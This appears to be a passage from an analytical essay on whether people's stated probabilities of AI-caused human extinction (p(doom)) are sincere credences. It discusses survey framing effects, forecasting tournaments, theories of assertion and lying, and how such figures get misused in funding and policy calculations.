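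The experiment most like a test of p(doom) paid people for forecasts. After Trump's election victory in 2024, Graham offered some Americans money for correctly predicting economic conditions, using predictions so that nobody could look up the answers. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that the results provided no evidence of expressive responding. Researchers could use this design for AI questions that will be settled within a year or two. But they could not pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so they would have to assume that someone who is honest about next year's AI models is also honest about extinction.

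### Numbers without a settled belief behind them

People can state a number they don't believe without wanting to mislead anyone or support a side. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, investigated surveys that asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Suspiciously many people had answered 50. In two studies, this excess disappeared when the researchers gave people a scale with the possible answers marked on it. People who could write any number had apparently used 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", as in having no idea.

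A minority of such answers can greatly raise a group's mean. Suppose 80 people each put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5%, and 20 write "50%" because they have no idea. The median is 5%, but the mean is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, answers to the question about the next century had the same median and almost the same mean. A minority who really were very worried would produce the same pattern, so these two figures alone don't show that anyone wrote 50% because they had no idea. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) treat the excess 50s as a problem for anyone who relies on such judgements, and look for ways to redistribute them across the scale.

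A much larger effect appeared in a public survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute asked 912 American college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead, after showing them examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The change of format reduced the estimates by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively.

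Insincerity does not easily explain this, because these people would have needed a reason to sound alarmed when writing a percentage and calm when writing odds. More probably, many of them thought that extinction was possible but very unlikely, had no number in mind, and chose one based on how the question was asked. On a percentage scale, 1% or 2% looks very low, but when the question gives an example about lightning, a very low chance means one in several million.

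This gives a critic less to test than exaggeration does. Someone who says 10% but believes 3% has a credence the critic can compare with their timeline. But these people may have had no settled credence at all, like a person whose answer depends on how an interviewer asks the question.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, which included rare events such as the 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn baby becomes president of the United States. In an online discussion, one reader proposed a further survey that would show some people these rare events as percentages, and others more common events, such as a die landing on five, as odds. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, since most already had views on the subject, and on superforecasters, since they are used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect would matter. If a change of format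 reduced AI experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their median of 3% for extinction by 2100 would become about 1 in 33,000. Changes of wording in the AI Impacts survey had far smaller effects, but every version of the question asked for a percentage.

### When a worse outcome seems likelier

People can also overestimate a probability because the outcome is so bad. In 1990, Elke Weber and Denis Hilton reported experiments on how people interpret expressions such as "likely" and "slight chance". People sometimes took the same expression to mean a higher probability when it described a more serious medical condition. In 2009, Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn found a related effect when they asked people to estimate a probability from an unambiguous display. People gave higher estimates for an extremely bad event than for a more neutral one, at least when someone could act to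 avoid it.

Harris and colleagues explained this by arguing that underestimating a serious, avoidable danger is usually worse than overestimating it, so it makes sense to lean towards the higher number. A person may do this knowingly or without noticing, and an onlooker would hear the same figure in both cases. If they don't notice, the number is a sincere report of a biased estimate. If they do it knowingly, it is closer to a warning.

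An audience can also mistake concern about how severe an outcome would be for a belief that it is likely. In October 2005, researchers asked public health experts and technology experts how likely bird flu was to start spreading efficiently between people. Most public health experts said around 10%, while the technology experts gave higher figures. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, the technology experts had probably seen how concerned the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. But the health experts expected about 15% of those infected to die, so a 10% chance was enough to concern them. Some people with a high p(doom) may have formed it in the same way, by watching alarmed AI researchers, in which case their figure would be sincere but based on a misunderstanding.

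Researchers can reduce this confusion by asking about likelihood and severity separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 AI experts rated the probability and severity of harm from 24 risks over three rounds, as well as their overall concern. An expert who is very worried about an unlikely disaster can record both the worry and the low probability, and so has less reason to raise the probability to express concern.

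### Experts with something to gain from accuracy

The XPT was designed to give people better reasons to be accurate than a podcast interview does. Superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts alone, discussed them in groups and revised them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes prizes for accuracy on the questions that would have an answer by 2024 or 2030, to be paid after those dates.

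These prizes couldn't cover extinction by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, partly because participants learn so slowly whether they were right. The problem is worse on public forecasting sites. The forum essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* relays a commenter's report that some people on Metaculus joked about giving low figures for extinction because nobody would score them if everyone died.

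For questions without a timely answer, the XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that if everyone else is trying hard to find the truth, your best prediction of their answers is your own careful estimate. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* questions this, arguing that more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth about extinction, and that future forecasters can copy the medians from the first tournament.

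The reward can also lead people to state a number they don't believe. Suppose a specialist thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.4%. If the organisers pay for predicting that median, the specialist has an incentive to write 0.4%. If they ask separately for the specialist's own probability, they get a more relevant number but have no way to reward an honest answer.

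The median probability that participants gave for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, although they were offered money for persuading others. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical of it. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

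People might be this stubborn if they gave the numbers to show which group they belonged to. They might also be this stubborn if the numbers were sincere and depended on deep assumptions, and the second project traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Membership of a community doesn't settle the matter either. About 42% of the XPT's specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists who attended may have raised their figures to fit in, or they may have gone because they were already worried.

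By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters also underestimated AI's test results in a set of forecasts from 2021 to 2023. They did so by more than any other group, and kept doing so after machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

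Nobody has suggested that these forecasters were insincere. They had prizes to win and reputations to protect, and they were still badly wrong, so a wildly inaccurate forecast is weak evidence of insincerity. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists working in their own fields.

The institute also compared each person's accuracy on the short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found almost no correlation. If people who gave high risk estimates were generally careless with numbers, they should have done worse on the short-term questions. But someone could take care over the questions that carried a prize and still choose their extinction figure to make a point.

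Accuracy would be a poor guide to sincerity even with a much longer record. AI as Normal Technology describes two hypothetical forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. One states it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, each would have to make around a trillion forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better Brier score. If they forecast the same events, luck would affect them more equally, but it would still take tens of thousands of forecasts. A person could therefore state 1% for every one-in-a-million danger throughout their career without it being detectable from their score.

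### Newer panels

More recent expert surveys make the conditions behind each figure clearer. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two rates of AI progress up to 2030.

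| AI progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures rise with later deadlines and faster progress, as credences should. If progress is rapid, the median for a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 is 15%, which is consistent with the 10% from AI. Someone who stated a p(doom) only to signal an attitude would have less reason to say 2% for one scenario and 10% for the other. But an expert who wanted to look reasonable could produce a coherent set of numbers without believing any of them. Still, the 0.08% figure shows that experts will give probabilities far below 1% when they think a danger is that unlikely.

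Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" for extinction within a decade is far above these medians, which are for a less severe disaster and reach only 5% by 2050 even with rapid progress. That makes Hubinger unusual among experts, but it doesn't show that the estimate is insincere.

The same panel also shows how an honest answer can be mistaken for a credence. In an earlier wave, its organisers described three possible levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panel members would eventually choose each as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would honestly have given the same answer. That expert would have been sure that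 most of the panel would reject "rapid", so the 23% would not have been their credence in rapid progress.

Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chance of various disasters. They put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of the world's population at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Their agreement with the experts doesn't show that the experts are sincere, because even though the systems have no motive to impress colleagues, they learned from text written by people who do.

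No published study seems to test directly whether people believe the AI risk figures they state. AI as Normal Technology says that claiming a high p(doom) seems to have become a way for people concerned about AI safety to show their identity and commitment, but it offers no experimental evidence for this. The party politics research suggests that allegiance probably affects some of the figures. It can't show how many, or by how much, because a survey respondent guessing about unemployment is in a very different position from a researcher who has spent ten years thinking about AI.

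### What people do about their own forecasts

Without such a test, many people judge sincerity by conduct. By that standard, Coxon's resignation is evidence of sincerity. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios, and Amodei has put it at 25%, yet both run companies that build advanced AI. Critics often infer that these executives don't believe their own numbers.

The usual reply is that others would build the technology anyway. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% if their company continues, and 30% if it stops and leaves the work to less careful rivals. On those estimates, continuing reduces the risk. The executive may also expect enormous benefits if things go well, or want the money. An executive with any of these motives could sincerely believe the 25% figure.

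This makes building AI weak evidence about what an executive believes. Suppose you think an executive who states a probability of 25% is equally likely to believe 25% or 1%. If 90% of executives who believe 25% would keep building, and 99% of those who believe 1% would, then learning that this executive keeps building should lower your confidence in their sincerity only from 50% to about 48%.

The reply commits the executive to a claim that a critic can check, which is that catastrophe is more likely if the company stops than if it continues. An executive who also says that the race between companies is the main source of danger needs to explain why one more company in the race makes the world safer. Their attitude to a general halt would be more informative than their decision to build, because no rival could take over the work if every company had to stop at once. An executive who opposes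 even an enforceable agreement to halt must think that the benefits justify a 25% risk, that the agreement would do more harm than good, or that the risk isn't really 25%.

Resigning is stronger evidence that someone is concerned, but it is a poor measure of how concerned they are. Coxon left Anthropic, whereas Hubinger agreed with the warning and stayed to work on alignment. Two people with the same credence could make these opposite choices if they disagreed about whether working inside the company reduced the danger or made it worse. Someone who put the risk at 2% might even resign on principle while someone who put it at 50% stayed because they thought they could help.

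The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who predict doom to trade on their forecasts, for instance by asking whether they have bet against the stock market. To make that bet, an investor borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. The trade benefits the investor only if prices fall before the investor dies. If superhuman AI first makes companies richer and then kills everyone without warning, share prices rise until the end and the investor loses money throughout. Someone who thinks doom is likely therefore has reason to make this bet only if they also expect other investors to panic beforehand. They can instead make a bet that pays them in advance, as Yudkowsky did with Caplan.

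People also ask whether worried researchers still pay into their pensions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will be dead in ten years. If $100 saved today grows by 5% a year, it will be worth about $163 by then, or about $114 on average after allowing for the 70% chance of being alive to spend it. Saving is therefore better than spending the $100 now, if a dollar is worth as much to them later as today. At 2% growth the average would be only about $85, so spending would be better. Paying into an ordinary pension can therefore be consistent with a high p(doom), and a critic would need to know the expected return before calling it hypocrisy.

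### Whether coherent people are more accurate

The accuracy theorems show that an incoherent person is less accurate than some coherent rival, but that rival is chosen to beat them and need not resemble any real person. The theorems therefore don't establish that incoherence is a sign of careless thinking about the subject, though critics often treat it as one. Experiments are needed to find out whether coherent people tend to know more.

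In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Christopher Karvetski and colleagues tested whether group forecasts improve when more coherent people get more weight. They asked people for extra probabilities that were logically related to the ones of interest, and used the answers to measure how incoherent each person was. They then adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. In data from two studies, this made group forecasts up to 30% better than a simple average.

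Their method also helps with people who write 50% when they have no idea. If someone gives 50% to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes, such as extinction by superhuman AI, survival alongside it and no superhuman AI at all, the total is 150%, and their answers count for less. If the only question had been about extinction, the same 50% would have looked like a confident warning.

Earlier studies often found little connection between individuals' coherence and their accuracy. Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues tested this again in *Clarifying the Relationship between Coherence and Accuracy in Probability Judgments* (2022), using a larger experiment with novice, occasional and expert poker players. They asked about poker because the correct probabilities are known. The groups with more accurate judgements were also more coherent, as were the more accurate individuals.

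Zhu and colleagues explain the connection between accuracy and coherence by supposing that people estimate a probability from possible cases they imagine. If an event has a true probability of 50% and a person imagines four cases to judge it and four new ones to judge its negation, each estimate will typically be off by about 25 percentage points, and their sum will miss 100% by about 35. With 100 cases per estimate, the typical errors are 5 and 7 points. Thinking of more cases therefore makes the person both more accurate and more coherent. But individual results depend heavily on luck, so small studies can miss the connection.

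This gives some support to critics who take incoherence as a sign of carelessness, but only as a tendency across many judgements, and one contradictory pair of figures from an interview is a very small sample. People estimating the risk that superhuman AI will kill everyone also lack the constant feedback that poker players get.

Inferring carelessness from incoherence also assumes that the stated numbers are sincere. A researcher who has thought hard about AI may give incoherent figures because they doubled the extinction figure to get attention. A critic who wants to detect carelessness should look for conflicts between numbers that the speaker had no reason to exaggerate. For example, someone who gives superhuman AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2036 probably hasn't considered the two dates together, since a wish to frighten people is unlikely to explain the conflict.

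## What a speaker owes listeners who take the number at face value

Suppose the researcher who gave 30% for extinction by superhuman AI and 20% for its arrival explains that they said "30%" only to alarm people. The researcher's own credences may be coherent, but a listener who believed both figures has incoherent credences and is open to a Dutch book. The explanation comes too late to help anyone who has already relied on the numbers.

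A person who states a probability in public lets other people use it, and may be responsible for how they use it, whatever the speaker meant. This is the best reason to think the incoherence criticism applies to speakers who were not reporting a belief.

### Answering for what others may infer

On the philosopher Robert Brandom's commitment account of assertion, someone who asserts a claim permits listeners to repeat it and draw conclusions from it, and takes on responsibility for justifying it if asked. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* traces the idea to Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared asserting something to signing a contract. The paper divides the commitment into two parts. Speakers are accountable, so others may criticise them if the claim is false. They also have a "discursive responsibility" to respond to a fair challenge by defending the claim or taking it back.

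Speakers can hardly be held accountable for a false p(doom), because if humanity survives, nobody can show that 30% was false. Their duty to answer challenges matters more. A listener who hears the researcher give 20% for superhuman AI is entitled to infer that the chance of its killing everyone is at most 20%, yet the researcher puts that chance at 30%. If the listener asks how both figures can be right, the researcher has to withdraw one, because they can't both be defended. Coherence is therefore a standard for what people say in public as well as for what they believe.

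How much a speaker owes listeners depends on how they offer the number. Marsili contrasts assertions with guesses and conjectures, such as a conjecture that the human race will go extinct in ten years. Someone who conjectures this can answer "How do you know?" by saying that they don't, but they still have to answer "What makes you think that?" Many p(doom)s in interviews are guesses of this kind, such as Krakovna's "off the top of my head" 20%. A speaker who calls a number a guess doesn't have to prove it, but their guesses about the same thing still have to be consistent. Someone who guesses that a jar holds fewer than 100 beans, and also that it holds more than 200, can't defend this by saying that both were guesses.

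Guessing doesn't excuse insincerity either. Marsili imagines a speaker at dinner with colleagues who bets that two absent coworkers are in bed together. The speaker knows that one of them never received an invitation and that the other stayed at the office to do the speaker's paperwork. The colleagues could rightly blame the speaker, even though it was only a guess.

The researcher has less excuse for giving the 30% only to express concern when they are testifying. If they give it to a parliamentary committee, they know that its members want to use the answer. If they are under oath, they are also swearing to the figure. A witness who wants only to convey alarm can say that they are alarmed without giving a number.

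A speaker who gives a number as a joke may not be committed to it at all. In *Just Kidding*, Alward (2021) divides the humour excuse into two stages, in which the speaker first denies making an assertion and then claims to have been speaking humorously. But the speaker's later claim isn't enough to make the excuse work. According to Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, a speaker is liable for what a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable listener to understand in that setting. A researcher who tells a conference dinner that their p(doom) is 100% before coffee and 50% after it hasn't committed to either number. But a researcher who says "30%" with a straight face on the evening news can't excuse it the next day as a joke.

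Camp notes that people who exaggerate usually keep some freedom over exactly what they claimed, but can't deny that they claimed something. Yampolskiy's string of nines need not commit him to odds of 100 million to 1, but it does commit him to the claim that doom is very likely.

### Whether context can cancel the commitment

Defenders of the expressive reply can accept all this and argue that the context in which someone states a p(doom) cancels the commitment. Sometimes it does. In a competitive debate, everybody knows that speakers may not believe the claims they have to defend, and nobody blames them if the claims are false. A speaker can also cancel the commitment by first saying "I'm not estimating anything, I just mean that I'm frightened". A listener who then does arithmetic with the number has ignored what the speaker said.

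Other contexts only make a challenge awkward. In Marsili's view, a eulogist who claims to have loved the deceased has still asserted this, and good manners keep listeners from questioning the claim. Similarly, people who answer an anonymous survey know that no one will confront them, but others would be entitled to criticise a false answer if they found out who gave it. Pressure can excuse a speaker without cancelling the assertion, as when the Inquisition forced Galileo to declare that the Sun goes round the Earth. A podcast host who keeps asking for a number exerts much less pressure, and guests such as Nanda have refused to give one.

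Whether the speaker gave an estimate then depends on what reasonable listeners would have understood at the time. AI researchers at a party who trade these numbers as badges might read very little into them, but a television audience is different. The Cosmos Institute describes the chief strategist of an investment research firm telling CNBC that it is 50/50 whether AI destroys humanity by the middle of the century, and says that the average viewer would understandably take this as an estimate of how likely it is. A speaker who later says "I was only expressing concern" can withdraw the number, but can't show that they never gave an estimate.

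### Lying and misleading with a percentage

A researcher whose credence is 15% but who says "30%" may be coherent and still be doing something wrong. Philosophers long defined a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, which doesn't fit well with credences. Marsili, in *Lying and Certainty*, proposes that a speaker lies if they are more confident that what they assert is false than that it is true. By that definition, anyone who asserted "AI will kill everyone" with a credence below one half would be lying. But a person who says "30%" is asserting something closer to "I am about 30% confident that AI will kill everyone", which a researcher at 15% knows to be false.

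When a statement expresses a degree of confidence, Marsili measures its insincerity by the gap between that confidence and the speaker's own. If a speaker is 75% confident, saying "certainly" or "perhaps" may misstate that confidence by about the same amount, but people judge the overstatement more harshly because "certainly" commits the speaker to more.

This doesn't show that stating a low p(doom) is more honest than stating a high one. An employee of an AI company who thinks extinction is 30% likely but says "1%" is overstating humanity's chance of survival, giving it as 99% when they believe it is 70%. The employee is more insincere than the researcher, because their stated number is 29 points from what they believe and the researcher's is 15 points away.

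In *Lying, risk and accuracy*, Krauss (2017) proposes that a speaker lies only if they expect a listener who trusts them to end up with less accurate credences. On this account, lying is wrong because of the expected damage to the listener, since people with inaccurate credences are less likely to get what they want.

If accuracy is measured by the Brier score, a speaker should expect to harm a listener by the increase in the squared distance between the listener's credence and the speaker's own. Suppose the researcher, whose credence is 15%, says "30%" to a listener at 10%, who believes it and moves to 30%. The squared distance rises from 0.0025 to 0.0225, an expected harm of 0.02. Another listener starts at 1%, discounts what they hear, and moves only to 15%. Their squared distance falls from 0.0196 to zero, so the exaggeration has helped them about as much as it harmed the first listener.

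People who exaggerate for a good cause often have the second listener in mind, but a speaker on television reaches both and can't exclude the trusting one. Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, also denies that a lie requires expected damage. If you tell someone a falsehood they are already certain of, you don't change their credence, but you have still lied. Marsili concludes that liars are to blame for being insincere, and usually also for the damage they expect to do. On that view, the researcher wrongs both listeners, though the second is better off.

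Some speakers have no view about the probability they state. According to Marsili, people who assert something without any opinion about whether it is true are misleading rather than lying. A person who says "15%" because an interviewer wanted a number, and would as readily have said 2%, misleads listeners into thinking the number is an estimate.

A critic can therefore justifiably object when a speaker gives two conflicting probabilities for the same event and date, even without knowing what the speaker believes. Either the speaker's credences are incoherent or at least one of the figures misrepresents them, and neither would do much to excuse the conflict.

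### The dilemma

The argument against using expression as an excuse can now be set out in four steps.

1. A stated figure either reports the speaker's credence, at least roughly, or it does not.
2. If it does, a conflict with the speaker's other credence reports counts against the speaker.
3. If it does not, the conflict doesn't show that the speaker's credences are incoherent.
4. A figure that doesn't report a credence can't serve as evidence of how large the risk is, or as an input to a calculation.

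A speaker who avoids the charge of incoherence by saying the number expresses concern has to stop using it as an estimate, and so does everyone who quotes it.

The first step applies to any figure that reports a credence, including rough figures and those that also voice alarm. Someone who means "somewhere between 5% and 15%" has given a rough figure that others can use, as long as they do the calculation with both ends of the range. The Cosmos Institute's stricter version of the dilemma therefore goes too far when it says that a p(doom) is either a rough heuristic that nobody should put into a calculation or a serious input that has to meet the standards for one.

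The fourth step is the weakest. Listeners can learn something even from an expression of alarm, since well-informed people are presumably more likely to be frightened of real dangers. Suppose a researcher would sound this alarmed 60% of the time if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and 30% of the time if it isn't. Hearing the alarm should double the odds a listener gives to a catastrophe, so someone who began at 5% should move to about 9.5%.

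A listener can treat the researcher's alarm as evidence that there is some danger, but that doesn't support the "30%", which played no part in the listener's calculation. "I'm terrified" would have moved the listener just as far. How far the listener should move depends on how much more often researchers sound alarmed when the danger is real than when it isn't. If they sound alarmed equally often either way, the listener should not move at all. The listener also can't tell from the alarm whether the researcher thinks extinction is likely, or unlikely but terrible. And if ten researchers are worried mainly because they have heard one another worrying, the listener shouldn't double the odds once for each of them.

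### An estimate for one audience and a figure of speech for another

Camp gives the example of Donald Trump, who called Barack Obama "the founder of ISIS" in August 2016. When he was given the chance to say he meant only that Obama had left a vacuum in which the group could grow, Trump insisted that he had meant what he said. After critics pointed out that the claim was false, he said he had been sarcastic.

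A person could treat a p(doom) in the same way. They give "30%" to a foundation, which multiplies it by the number of people alive and makes a grant. When a critic points out that they gave superhuman AI only a 20% chance of being built, they reply that nobody should take such numbers literally, but they don't tell the foundation.

A speaker who states a probability and then calls it a figure of speech when someone objects receives the trust people give to an estimate without accepting the duty to defend it. This is a fault even if their credences are coherent, say 10% and 20%, and even if they never mentioned a timeline. Marsili points out that the risk of criticism gives people a reason to speak truthfully and gives listeners a reason to believe them. If speakers can always escape criticism this way, listeners have less reason to believe a careful forecaster who says 10% and means it.

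A scientist can give colleagues a range and tell a television audience that the danger is like that of a bus crash, as long as they would give both audiences the same answer if asked whether the number was their credence.

### From a remark to a calculation

Compilers of p(doom) tables put rough guesses, conditional estimates and exaggerations in one column, where they look alike. Readers then interpret the numbers in their own ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, thought the figure would have to be about a thousand times lower to fit that label, or roughly 0.015%.

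Others use the figures to calculate expected lives saved. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes joining the advisory panel of an institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He reasons that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and 0.1% of that is 8.3 million.

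This calculation doesn't require a p(doom), because Gowers simply supposes a 0.1% reduction in the risk. But the reduction can't be larger than the risk itself. If the risk is under 0.01%, as LeCun has said, eliminating it would save fewer than 830,000 expected lives. The calculation also assumes that 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it meant a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk was 10%, the answer would again be 830,000. Anyone who took that 10% from a speaker who was only expressing worry would be mistaking the worry for an estimate of the risk.

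Conflicting figures can distort an economic model in stranger ways. An economist might take both of the researcher's figures from a table to calculate the chance that superhuman AI arrives by 2036 and people survive. The result would be −10%. If the model assumes that incomes rise by 50% in that outcome, it adds −5% to the average forecast. If the model assumes that incomes double, it adds −10%, so the forecast gets worse as the assumed benefits of AI grow. Knowing that the researcher said "30%" for effect would explain the negative probability, but the economist would still need a different number.

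Large sums of money can depend on such calculations. The Cosmos Institute notes that effective altruists have directed hundreds of millions of dollars to reducing existential risk from AI, and that Open Philanthropy used subjective probabilities to compare that work with causes such as global health and farm animal welfare.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the figures in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on these probabilities, even when people state them sincerely. They say there are three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that each fails for extinction by AI.

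The usual way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Another way is to derive it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate from the thousands of small ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments will respond to it, so forecasters rely on their own judgement. A good record on elections doesn't show that a forecaster can judge extinction, and forecasting scores barely penalise people who overstate very rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published forecasts mostly reflect how much different groups worry about AI.

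Narayanan and Kapoor also think that forecasters have reasons to lean high. Their more troubling point is that people who already fear AI are more likely to join the field, and then hear their fears repeated. Their complaint about scoring is weaker. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. A proper scoring rule rewards them for stating the average, 3.7%, though their middle value is 1%. But on the usual view of credences, 3.7% is this person's credence.

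Their deeper, political objection is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject, and "an expert feels that it's 10%" is not one. They recommend policies that would help whatever the risk turns out to be, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty cuts both ways. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and policies should be good whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable rule for a government, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

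A government also can't avoid acting as if the risk had some size. If a measure costs a thousandth of the damage it would prevent, a government that rejects it because the probability is unknown acts as it would if it thought the probability was below 0.1%. Some policies may help at any level of risk, but a worldwide halt to AI development makes sense only if the danger is substantial, so somebody has to judge whether it is.

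Another reader made a point that supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that people do nothing about it. But AI exists only if people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. It is therefore unclear what "the risk without any action" would mean for AI, though a policymaker needs some such baseline to work out what a policy would change.

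These objections apply to coherent and sincere figures too, so a speaker can't answer them by showing that their p(doom) fits their timeline.

### Who is at fault when a remark becomes data

Narayanan and Kapoor hold policymakers responsible for avoiding the misuse of probabilities. They want forecasters to explain the method and evidence behind each forecast, but don't ask them to stop publishing.

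Commitment accounts suggest that responsibility is more divided. Someone who repeats a claim can pass challenges back to the person who made it, but only challenges to what that person said. If the researcher told a news programme "30%" without qualification and a table lists 30%, the researcher has to answer for it. If they said "30% if companies carry on as they are" and the compiler dropped the condition, the compiler is at fault, as Shendruk was for moving Hubinger's deadline to 2030. A compiler who lists the 100% from the conference dinner is solely responsible for it.

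The person who does the calculation has a duty as well. An economist who takes a probability of extinction from a podcast should ask what the speaker meant by it, just as they would ask what a company's sales figures included. If the speaker learns that a foundation has misunderstood their number and doesn't correct it when a short email would do, they share the blame from then on.

### Questions to ask before charging incoherence

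A critic who wants to be fair can put three questions to the speaker.

1. What event did you mean, by what date, and on what condition?
2. What was the number for?
3. Do you stand by it, at least roughly, as your credence?

It is better to ask these questions about each figure separately, before mentioning the conflict. Once the researcher knows that the 30% clashes with the 20%, "I was only expressing concern" becomes a convenient answer, and both the researcher and the questioner may be unable to tell whether it is true.

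| The researcher's answer | What the critic can fairly say |
|---|---|
| Both figures are my credences about the same date | The credences are incoherent, and at least one has to change |
| The 30% assumed that someone builds the AI | The figures are consistent, but the 30% needed its condition |
| I said 30% to alarm people, and my credence is 15% | The credences are consistent, but the 30% misled people |
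| I have no credence about extinction | The 30% was not an estimate, and nobody should list it as one |
| No answer | If both figures report credences, they conflict |

A speaker who says that a figure was meant to express concern should be willing to say so to everyone who is using it as an estimate. If they aren't, the critic has a reason to doubt that explanation.

### What to say instead of a p(doom)

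Conditional figures are the most informative substitute for a single overall probability. A researcher who says "40% if someone builds superhuman AI by 2036" lets listeners combine the figure with their own timelines. A listener who thinks there is a 20% chance of such AI by then gets 8%, and one who thinks the chance is 50% gets 20%. But journalists can drop the condition, and some conditions are misleading. For example, a figure that assumes superhuman AI is built with today's methods may overstate the danger if its eventual builders have better methods.

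A speaker who gives a range shows listeners how much any calculation based on it depends on a guess. Suppose a foundation is considering a programme that would remove a hundredth of the risk. With a p(doom) of 5% to 15%, the programme would save between about 4 million and 12 million lives in expectation.

Words suit people who want to convey worry. In 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with it but call it "admirably blunt", since it involves no pretence of measurement. But words can mislead more than numbers do. Krauss imagines a speaker who is 51% confident of a claim and simply asserts it, which moves a listener from 50% to 80% confidence. Asserting "AI will kill us all" could have that effect, even though hearing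 "51%" would hardly have moved the listener.

The Cosmos Institute would rather have researchers make claims that experiments can refute, for example that a certain kind of training will make a model deceptive. It is easier to hold people to these claims, though the institute concedes that the claims alone don't show how to divide money between AI safety and preparing for pandemics.

Yudkowsky's question about the minimum policy that would prevent extinction gets directly at what many alarmed people want to communicate. It is harder to answer than it looks, because the person has to decide whose policy is meant and whether a treaty that cut the risk from 50% to 5% would count as preventing extinction, which again involves probabilities. The answer also has to be consistent with the person's other beliefs. Someone who says that only a worldwide halt beginning next year would be enough, but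 also thinks that nobody will build superhuman AI before 2060, still has to explain why the halt can't wait.
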